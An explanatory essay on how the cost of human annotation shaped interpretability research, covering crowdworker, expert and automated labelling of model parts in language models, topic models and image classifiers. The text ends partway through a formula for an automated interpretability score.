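# How the cost of human annotation shaped which models interpretability research studied

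## What interpretability research has to pay for

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained machine learning model. An automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, in a language model or an image classifier. Developers design that process, but they do not write the rules the model ends up using and mostly do not know them. Interpretability researchers examine the parts of the trained model and try to work out what they do.

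Somebody has to look at those parts and record a judgement about each one, which is called annotation. For a long time people did nearly all of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field has needed a great deal of manual effort and has typically studied models smaller than the frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The effort might have led researchers to choose small models, since labour costs money and bigger models have more parts, but the paper does not claim this. Closed weights, computing costs, the available tools or a preference for simple models could produce the same pattern.

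### Parts and labels

The subject model is the model whose internals researchers study. It passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a stack of layers, each containing neurons, also called units. Each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. If a neuron in an image classifier produces 9.1 for a dalmatian, 7.4 for a poodle and 0 for a teapot, a reasonable first guess is that it responds to dogs.

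To guess more systematically, researchers run many inputs through the model and pick those with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. In language models, each word or word fragment (a token) gets its own activation, so the examples are text snippets with the active words marked. A July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI used snippets in which the active words were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would write down "idioms", and this short description is called a label, or explanation.

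Labels made this way can mislead because people see patterns easily. Sharkey and colleagues warn that top-activating examples yield plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen combinations of neurons. Researchers should therefore check the labels, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes several ways to do so. They can pay people to judge whether a label fits the top examples. They can measure how well the activations overlap with a dataset in which people have already marked the concepts, which reuses earlier annotation work. Or they can have a language model predict the activations from the label and compare its predictions with the actual activations, which takes computing power.

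Single neurons proved hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, often across many neurons, that each stand for one thing. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which would be labeled something like "misspellings".

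The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Kim and colleagues worked with one for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. At the layer they chose, Gemma represents each token as a list x of 3,584 numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a list f of 16,384 numbers by computing f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned parameters and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then computes an approximation of x from f. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises non-zero entries in f, so that typically fewer than 1% of the entries are active for any one input. Each entry of f is a feature, so training produces 16,384 unlabelled features for this one layer.

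A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one piece of a model's computation. The standard example uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model completes with "Mary". Some attention heads (components that move information between words) detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers establish this by replacing one head's output with its output on a different sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

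### Crowdworkers, experts and automated labellers

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and have no special training. They are plentiful and have no stake in the result, and a question like "which of these 15 pictures contain a lizard?" doesn't require an expert. But *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% when it tested workers on five neurons with unambiguous concepts.

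When a concept is rare, a worker with an error rate of about 13% will produce mostly false labels. If one picture in a thousand shows a lizard, the worker will wrongly tick about 130 pictures and correctly tick at most one. Crowd studies therefore pay several people for the same judgement. Taking the majority of three workers lowers the error rate to about 4.6% if their mistakes are independent, but that still leaves about 46 false ticks. Extra raters also cannot supply missing knowledge, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that a crowd may favour simple labels over ones that take expertise to recognise.

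In expert review, researchers inspect the parts themselves. An expert can notice a pattern that nobody asked about, devise a test for it and drop the idea if the test fails. Circuit work depends on this. But experts are scarce and slow, and they disagree. Kim and colleagues paid three interpretability researchers $70 an hour to judge whether features and their machine-written labels were sound. Using software built for the task, each made between 138 and 168 judgements in about two hours, or one every 40 to 55 seconds. At that pace, one person would need 180 to 250 hours to judge all 16,384 features of the one layer. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

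Published expert labels can also be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had described the head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 varied texts it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

An automated labeller is a model, now usually a language model, that writes or scores labels in place of a person. It is very cheap, with EleutherAI's lowest cost estimate for GPT-2 at less than a tenth of a cent per feature. Its quality seems to depend on the question. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would activate on given texts, and the model's answers matched the people's 97.3% of the time. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators rated the interpretability of 100 features,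 and their scores differed by less than two points on 98 of them.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138. Both accepted 103, so the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features the model accepted. Matching a text to a given label is probably easier than deciding whether a feature captures a psychological concept. Kim and colleagues stress that when one language model writes the label and another checks it, a mistake that both tend to make goes unnoticed.

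### The basic sum

For human labelling, the bill is a product of four numbers:

cost = number of parts × examples per part × raters per example × price per judgement

In a hypothetical study, a team labels 10,000 neurons by having 3 raters judge each of 20 examples per neuron, at 2 cents per judgement. The 600,000 judgements cost $12,000, or $1.20 per neuron. At the same rates, labelling ten million features would cost $12 million. Costs in real crowd studies have the same structure, although the numbers vary. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 72 cents to check one label on one neuron, and estimated that the same check would cost about $600 if three raters looked at every image in their dataset.

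Larger models cost more to annotate because they have more parts to label. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Google has published autoencoders of different sizes for each, so the cost depends heavily on which autoencoders a team wants to label.

| What the team labels | Parts | Cost at the invented rates |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of features from any model | 100 | $120 |
| One layer of Gemma 2 9B, smaller autoencoder | 16,384 | about $20,000 |
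| All 42 layers, smaller autoencoders | 688,128 | about $830,000 |
| All 42 layers, larger autoencoders (131,072 features each) | 5,505,024 | about $6.6 million |

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated that the whole published collection for two Gemma 2 models contains tens of millions of features. They expected hundreds of millions, if not billions, for Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters.

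The cost of annotating neurons can grow more slowly than the model does. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. A model made 100 times larger only by widening its layers therefore has about 10 times as many neurons to label.

A rater can judge a picture at a glance but has to read a snippet of text, so each judgement tends to cost more for language models. The cost calculation fits attention heads poorly, because a head produces a pattern of links between words, which a single activation per input does not describe.

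The table's first row matters most for the argument about cost. The total becomes very large only when a team labels every feature, and many teams do not. According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect autoencoder features by hand typically sample around a hundred, which costs the same in a small model as in a large one. A sample is enough to estimate what share of the features make sense. It is no use for finding out whether any feature in the model tracks deception, because that feature would most likely fall outside the sample. Label prices should therefore push researchers towards small models mainly when their question requires labels for all or nearly all features.

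### Computing, expert time and access

Before labelling can begin, researchers have to run the subject model over a large body of data and store the activations. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of text. Training autoencoders costs still more, because each typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the expense might be prohibitive for larger models. Automated labelling removes crowdworkers' wages but adds to the computing costs. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to generate labels without collecting activating examples, partly because collecting them at scale is inefficient.

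Expert time is the expense that the sum estimates least accurately. The six published circuit analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected cover between 8 and 64 components each, so paying per component would cost very little. But such analyses have typically taken several researchers and a lot of time, because each component needs its own series of hypotheses and experiments. Finding the components is also hard because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, any subset of a network might be the circuit. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

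Researchers also need access to a model's activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its activations. If a company offers a model only through a service that returns text, outsiders cannot see the activations, and even free labels would not help them. The cost that first stops a study from growing is its limiting cost, and lowering any other cost will not let the study grow.

### What would count as evidence

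A paper can have a large annotation bill and a small subject model without one having led to the other. The most direct evidence of a link is an author saying that annotation costs limited the choice of model. Oikarinen and colleagues come close, writing that time and budget confined their crowd study to a few models and layers. This is good evidence that these constraints limited how much they studied, but weaker evidence that they limited model size, because the paper does not say that a larger budget would have been spent on a larger model.

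A fall in label prices helps test whether cost kept researchers on small models, without relying on what they say about their motives. The old price was probably holding them back if they move to larger models soon after labels become cheap, and probably was not if they keep using the same small models after labels become a hundred times cheaper. The test is imperfect because other things change in the same years, notably the price of computing and the supply of open-weight models. Fewer other things changed in a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, who cut their costs by an estimated factor of 150 by choosing more informative images and combining ratings statistically. They used the saving for a broader study, comparing five labelling methods on 200 neurons in two ordinary image classifiers, rather than for larger models.

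One can also compare groups that face the same label prices but have different budgets. If the richer groups choose larger models, money mattered, but not necessarily money for annotation, because a company that trains its own frontier models also has the weights and the computers to run them. The comparison is evidence about annotation only where the poorer group could have obtained and run the same model.

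Annotation costs can also affect which models researchers study years later, and all of these tests may miss that effect. In a 2026 study, Haklay and colleagues built their automated researcher on Claude Opus 4.1, a far more capable model than any it analysed. They needed test circuits that human experts had already explained in print, so five of the six came from versions of GPT-2 or from Pythia-160M, where experts had done that work years earlier.

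## Topic models: paid crowdworkers and the score that replaced them

Topic models are a useful early case because their developers stopped testing them on people even though the tests cost very little. A topic model sorts a large collection of documents by theme without anyone naming the themes beforehand. It learns a number of topics chosen by the researcher, often 50 or 100. Each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. An article about downloading films might be 60% a topic whose most likely words include "computer", "technology" and "internet", and 40% a topic with "play", "film" and "movie". The topics come without labels, so the researcher reads the most likely words of each one to decide what it is about.

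### Finding the intruder

In 2009 most papers on topic models printed a few sensible-looking topics but usually evaluated the model by how well it predicted the words of unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether the topics made sense to people.

In the word-intrusion test, a worker sees six words in random order. Five are the likeliest words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder, a word that is unlikely in this topic but likely in another. The worker has to pick the odd one out, which is easy for "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic has no theme, people have to guess. The score for a topic is its model precision:

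model precision = Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω) / S

Here ω is the true intruder, iₛ is the word that worker s picked, S is the number of workers, and 1(...) equals one when the two words match and zero otherwise. The formula gives the share of workers who found the intruder.

A topic with the words "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" scored high. One with "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis" scored very low, because seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had put it in the topic.

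The topic-intrusion test checks how the model assigns topics to documents. A worker reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics and picks the one that does not belong. Three of the topics have high shares of the document under the model, and the fourth, the intruder, has a low share. The researchers score each answer by subtracting the logarithm of the chosen topic's share from the logarithm of the intruder's share. If the intruder has a share of 0.01 and the worker picks a topic with a share of 0.3, the score is about −3.4. The average over workers is the topic log odds, which is at best zero. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored well, and the wide-ranging article "Book" scored badly.

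The team trained three types of model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture of topics separately, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) draws all the mixtures from one common distribution, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also allows some topics to occur together more than others. The team trained each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and again on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for a total of 18 models and 1,800 topics.

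Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned between $0.07 and $0.15 for a job of ten tasks, and eight workers did each job. Ten tasks therefore cost between $0.56 and $1.20, or about 6 to 12 cents per topic. Testing all 1,800 topics once would have cost about $100 to $216. Each topic does seem to have been tested once, since a later description of the data gives eight judgements per topic, each on a slightly different version of the word list. The estimate excludes the topic-intrusion test, the platform's fees and any trial runs.

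The paid crowdworkers' judgments disagreed with the usual measure, which was how well a model predicted unseen documents. CTM generally predicted best, but its topics scored worst with the crowdworkers, and LDA's mostly scored best. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with less interpretable topics. Part of CTM's poor result may come from the test, because an intruder taken from a closely related topic is hard to spot.

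The workers' limited general knowledge also affected the models. Early trials had required too much of it, so Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from both collections before training. This is a small but clear case of annotation shaping what researchers studied, though the reason was not the workers' pay.

### A formula in place of the crowd

*Reading Tea Leaves* ended with the suggestion that someone might build a computational stand-in for the human judgements. Several groups tried. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, objected that the need for human annotation prevented large-scale evaluation, and tested several automatic scores against people. The one that became standard was normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words a and b it is:

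NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the probability that a short stretch of text contains the word a, and P(a, b) is the probability that it contains both a and b. Researchers estimate these from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. Suppose "gallery" and "museum" each appear in 1% of ten-word stretches and appear together in 0.5%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so the numerator is log 50, or about 3.9. The denominator is −log 0.005, or about 5.3, which gives an NPMI of 0.74. Two words score 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they never appear apart. A topic's coherence score is the sum or average of the NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

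Lau and colleagues reused the 2009 topics and paid for an average of 8.4 new ratings per topic on a three-point scale. When they averaged over all of a model's topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news. For single topics the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74, about as high as one worker's agreement with the rest. NPMI was worse at predicting how often workers would find the intruder in a single topic. Those correlations were 0.56 and 0.63, while two halves of the crowd agreed with each other at 0.74 and 0.77.

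These are good results, but the two highest figures each come from only nine models, all of them pLSI, LDA or CTM. The results support using NPMI to compare models of those kinds. It was an open question whether NPMI would work for other kinds.

### Old validation, new models

The next generation of topic models used neural networks, and their developers reported higher NPMI than LDA could reach. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed forty papers on such models, published between 2015 and 2021, and found that all of them claimed more coherent topics without a systematic human evaluation. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, found that extensive validation was also becoming rare among social scientists, who use topic models for measurement, or at least that papers did not report it systematically.

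There were three reasons to doubt that the 2014 validation still held. Some neural models had NPMI values well above the range in which anyone had compared the score with human judgments. Many also built on word representations that encode which words occur together, which is what NPMI measures, so they could score well without giving a reader a better account of the documents. Developers also often chose the version of a model with the highest score, and a measure tends to become less informative once people select for it.

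So Hoyle and colleagues ran the missing human study. They compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with 50 topics per model and collection, 300 in all. They used a simulation to estimate that they needed at least fifteen people per topic to detect realistic differences, so the eight per topic in the 2009 and 2014 studies were too few. They collected about 15 ratings and 26 attempts to find an intruder for each topic. Workers earned $2.50 or $3 per survey, equivalent to $15 an hour, and the whole project cost $2,084.91, including a pilot.

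D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. In human evaluations, D-VAE did better at word intrusion but LDA got better ratings, and the gaps were smaller than expected from the automatic scores. To test how often NPMI was misleading, the team repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI, depending on the test and the texts, matched no meaningful difference in the human judgements. Even the best variant of a related score, C_v, was wrong in about a fifth of such cases.

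The workers' answers were also a source of error, because they depended partly on what the workers knew. D-VAE tended to produce specialised topics, such as "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". Workers knew most of the words about 70% of the time for D-VAE and over 90% of the time for the other two models. Those who knew the fungus words rated that topic 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.1 among those who didn't. Another topic combined "bedroom", "bath" and "taxes", and only 23% of workers found its intruder, although anyone who knew the newspaper's property listings would recognise the topic. But when the team dropped the answers of people who didn't know the words, the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

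### What later studies found

A follow-up by some of the same researchers avoided new ratings. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) compared LDA with four neural models on documents that people had already sorted into categories. The neural models matched those categories less well, and their topics changed more between runs. None of 35 further papers proposing neural topic models had compared models on how much topics changed between runs.

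By then language models could rate topics too. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the same 300 topics. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for NPMI and a maximum of about 0.65, given how much the human raters disagreed. On word intrusion, ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders, almost the same as the workers' 71.2%, but it succeeded on different topics, so its correlation with them (0.36) was slightly below NPMI's (0.40). Matching the workers' success rate evidently doesn't make a model a good substitute for them, which also matters when language models label neurons.

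In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task. People read some of a topic's documents and keywords, wrote a label, and judged how well seven other documents fitted it. NPMI's correlation with the resulting ranking of topics was close to zero or slightly negative. The best language models did about as well as one randomly chosen worker. The researchers acknowledge that this is a modest standard, because disagreement among several people is itself a strong sign of a bad topic. LDA, by then about twenty years old, did at least as well as the two newer topic models.

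The newest human study also suggests that C_v can disagree with human judgement, though it had few raters. For *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues paid ten philosophy students for almost 4,000 judgements on topics from philosophy of science journals. Of the six model types, Top2Vec had the highest coherence score but the lowest word-intrusion accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest score and the highest accuracy, 90%.

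### Why developers dropped a cheap test

Researchers in this field do blame cost. Prouteau and colleagues write that the cost of human annotation partly explains the preference for automatic scores, and *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024), a paper on language models as judges, limited its human comparison to 200 documents per the same reasoning. The price did rise steeply as studies became more careful and paid better:

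| Human study | Topics | People per topic | Approximate cost per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, 2009 | 1,800 | 8 | 6 to 12 cents |
| Hoyle and colleagues, 2021 | 300 | about 15 for ratings, 26 for intrusion | $7, pilot included |
| Hoyle and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | at least 4 | $15 to $17, before bonuses |

In the 2025 study, the team called testing all the topics "cost-prohibitive" and sampled eight of every fifty. At their rates, testing all 300 would have cost about $4,800 before bonuses, which is a lot for some university groups.

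Still, price is a poor explanation for the pattern across all forty papers. At 2009 rates, a word-intrusion test of three models with 50 topics each on two collections would have cost between $17 and $36. A team that could not afford fifteen raters per topic could have afforded eight or tested a sample of topics. Researchers tested a sample of 20 to 40 topics per collection for a later paper, *Prompting Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (2023), because they did not trust NPMI.

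Delay probably mattered more than price. Developers use a score many times while building a model, and Hoyle and colleagues tried 164 settings for each type of model in 2021. If people judged 50 topics for every setting, they would have to judge 8,200 topics for one type of model on one collection. That would cost between $460 and $980 at the 2009 price and about $57,000 at the 2021 price, and developers would have to wait for the crowdworkers after each round of changes. A formula gives a score immediately. This explains why developers wanted an automatic score during development, but not why they didn't run even one human test of the finished model.

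That last test also takes work beyond what the raters are paid to do. The 2021 team wrote instructions, ran a pilot, calculated how many raters it needed and added sixteen nonsense topics to catch careless answers. A new crowd may also judge differently from an old one, so a fair comparison requires paying people to rate the older models again. Everyone should get the same number from NPMI, though in practice about three quarters of the papers that used a coherence score did not say which reference collection they had used. After 2014, developers could also cite a published correlation above 0.9 as a reason not to ask people. A trusted substitute would make even a $36 test look unnecessary, though the survey of forty papers did not establish the developers' motives.

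None of this pushed the field towards smaller models. Testing fifty topics cost the same whether LDA or a neural network had learned them, and developers moved to neural models that took much longer to train. One run on the *New York Times* articles took about 9 minutes for LDA and about 1,300 for ETM. The price of labels had never favoured LDA, and neural methods were spreading throughout language processing in those years. The move therefore probably wasn't a response to cheaper evaluation, although it came after the automatic score had made evaluation nearly free. Cheap scoring more plausibly affected how many versions developers could try and how long they could go without asking a reader whether the topics made sense.

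## Image classifiers: crowd labels, fixed concept lists and automated scores

Research on image classifiers followed a similar path. Researchers first paid crowdworkers to describe the parts of a network, then reused labels that others had already paid for, and later used other models for much of the judging. An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "dalmatian" or "bedroom". For most of the 2010s the best ones were convolutional networks, in which each unit checks for the same pattern at every position in the picture. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, for each picture. If a unit responds to lamps, the highest values in its map are where the lamps are.

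The same few networks appear in nearly all of this work: AlexNet (2012), GoogLeNet and VGG-16 (2014), and ResNet (2015). Developers usually trained them on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and published the trained networks for anyone to download. They were the obvious networks to study, so finding cases where the price of labels affected the choice takes some care.

### Workers name the units

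Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked whether a network trained with scene labels but no object labels also learns to detect objects. They compared two networks that used the AlexNet design. One was trained on ImageNet's categories, and the other on 2.4 million pictures from the Places collection, which were labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

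For each unit, the team picked the 60 pictures that activated it most, marked the regions responsible, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker first typed what the regions had in common, for example "car" or "vertical lines". The worker then rejected the pictures that didn't fit and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. The team mixed in three decoys that did not activate the unit, and a worker could submit the task only after rejecting them.

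If 48 of the 60 pictures fit the theme, the unit has a precision of 80%. The team compared the networks using the units that scored above 75%, which were about 60% of each layer. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The same layer of the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. Overall, the scene network had more units for objects than the ImageNet network, which had been trained to classify objects.

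Crowd workers labeled 2,752 units across five layers of both networks. Zhou and colleagues say they used untrained workers because they expected them to bring fewer biases. Low cost may have been another reason. They allowed free text so that a fixed vocabulary would not hide interesting properties. They chose these networks because their question required two of the same design trained on different pictures. Some of the same researchers had already built Places and trained the scene network, and AlexNet was a standard design.

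### Labels that other people had paid for

With this method, every new network needs a new round of workers, and their free-text answers are hard to count because one person writes "lamp" and another "light". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a fixed list of concepts and pictures in which people had already marked them. It merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Labels for objects, parts and materials mark the exact pixels, those for scenes and textures apply to whole pictures, and software added the colour labels.

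The method labels a unit in four steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all the values in those maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with those that people labelled with each concept, and assign the concept with the greatest overlap.

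The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

Here Mₖ(x) is the set of pixels in picture x where unit k exceeds its threshold, L꜀(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, and the sums run over the pictures. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 6,000, and 1,500 are in both sets. The union is 14,500 pixels, so the score is about 0.10. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeded 0.04, and measured a layer's interpretability by how many different concepts had a detector. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the networks ranked in the same order when the team changed it.

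Testing another network required no new labels, so the team could compare 24 networks. They were versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 trained on different data or tasks. Ten had learned without human labels, for example by colouring black-and-white photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet.

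Free labels also made it practical to compare single units with arbitrary combinations of units. The team replaced the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo so that the network would classify exactly as before. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore matched human concepts much better than the random mixtures did, which gave researchers a reason to label units one by one. The team repeated the measurement for partial rotations and for snapshots taken during training, each of which would have needed another round of crowdworkers under the earlier method.

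Bau and colleagues hired crowd workers once, to check the automatic labels on the scene-trained AlexNet. Workers saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

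The method's main weakness is that it can only find concepts on the list. A unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk", and one that people had described as "windows" received "chequered". The method misses concepts that nobody expected, relations such as grass near animals, and distinctions finer than the list makes. It also favours networks whose concepts happen to be on the list. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that Broden suits scene-trained networks better than ImageNet networks, whose later layers distinguish animal species that Broden lacks. That could inflate the scene networks' lead, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because Zhou and colleagues had also found more object units in their scene network using free-text descriptions.

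### Sixty thousand descriptions and a trained labeller

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) bought one large set of human descriptions and used it to train an automated labeller called MILAN, so that they could get free-text labels without hiring workers for every network. For each of 20,272 units, three workers each saw 15 pictures with the active regions highlighted and summarised them in a sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents. The descriptions cost about $4,900 in total, or 24 cents per unit, before platform fees.

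The units came from seven networks: two AlexNets, two ResNet-152s, two BigGANs (which generate pictures) and DINO. DINO is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Workers described only the first 100 units in each DINO layer.

MILAN combines two estimates. One is p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of picture regions E. The other is p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of:

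log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost anything. In an invented example, "objects" has probability 0.02 for these regions and 0.05 in general, which gives a score of −3.3. "Splashes of water" has probability 0.015 for these regions and 0.00001 in general, which gives a higher score of −1.9, so MILAN selects it.

On networks left out of its training data, MILAN came closer to the human descriptions than Network Dissection did. For the ImageNet AlexNet, MILAN scored 0.38 for textual similarity and Network Dissection scored 0.24. MILAN did less well when the new network was very different, scoring 0.27 when trained on image generators and tested on classifiers. It also made odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments "noodle dishes". The human descriptions are a loose standard, though, since workers who described the same unit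 often disagreed in wording and sometimes in substance.

Once trained, MILAN could label units in other networks without more workers. Hernandez and colleagues ran it on 12 networks trained on ImageNet with blurred faces, and on their counterparts trained on the ordinary version. It found 142 units for faces in the networks trained on blurred faces and 213 in the others, so blurring reduced the number of such units but did not eliminate them. They also trained a small ResNet on pictures with category names written in the corner, then tested it on pictures with misleading names. MILAN identified 300 units for text among the 1,024 they examined, and removing 13 of these raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. One purchased set of labels thus supported work on more than two dozen other networks, but these were also ordinary ImageNet classifiers or close variants.

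In 2023 Oikarinen and Weng removed the need for pictures with concept labels. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture and was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. If the pictures that CLIP matches best with "lizard" are also the ones that activate a unit, "lizard" is a good label for the unit. Researchers can add a concept by adding a word to the concept list. The method still depends on the people who wrote the captions, but interpretability researchers don't have to pay for their work.

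### Can people predict what a unit will do?

A label can sound right without helping anyone predict when the unit will be active. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could make this prediction without labels. A participant sees nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine from the opposite extreme. The participant then sees two new pictures, one from each extreme, and tries to pick the one that activates the unit strongly, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

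The study tested whether larger models or more training data made units easier to understand. Its nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, and two of the nine had trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

The team tested a random sample of 84 units per model. They had calculated from a pilot that about this many units, with 30 answers each, would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models. That took 63 participants per model, each paid $2.79 for 40 real trials plus practice and attention checks. The team recorded 133,310 answers in total, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

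People were right about 80% of the time. GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, scored better than ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, although most differences between the nine models were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell sharply in a harder version of the task, where the test pictures activated the unit slightly less strongly, so the 80% mostly reflects how well people understood extreme cases.

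The GoogLeNet result is also less certain than it looked in 2023. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Evidently they can solve some trials by ruling out the wrong picture. In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 27 above it for ViT-B/32, so the models' order reverses. The control did not include GoogLeNet, so it is unknown whether its lead would survive the same correction.

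Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using two other tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new picture, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the six models. Among models of the same size, the one trained to predict ImageNet's labels scored 86 on the clicking task, while four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. More accurate models were not reliably easier or harder to interpret, though six models are too few to settle the question.

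Zimmermann and colleagues write that they could not test every vision model in their 2023 study because experiments with people are expensive. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. But they sampled 84 units from each model, so a larger model cost no more to add than a smaller one. A later paper put the cost of the whole study at $12,000 or more, which is at least 16 cents per usable answer. At that rate, the basic test cost about $400 per model. It would have cost the same for the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, almost 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. The team left that model out because its developers had not released the weights.

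### From nine models to 835

The follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that scores how similar two pictures look. DreamSim's developers had tuned it on human judgements of similarity, so the new method still depends on earlier annotation.

For each test picture q, the method computes its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ(q). If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is:

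p = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

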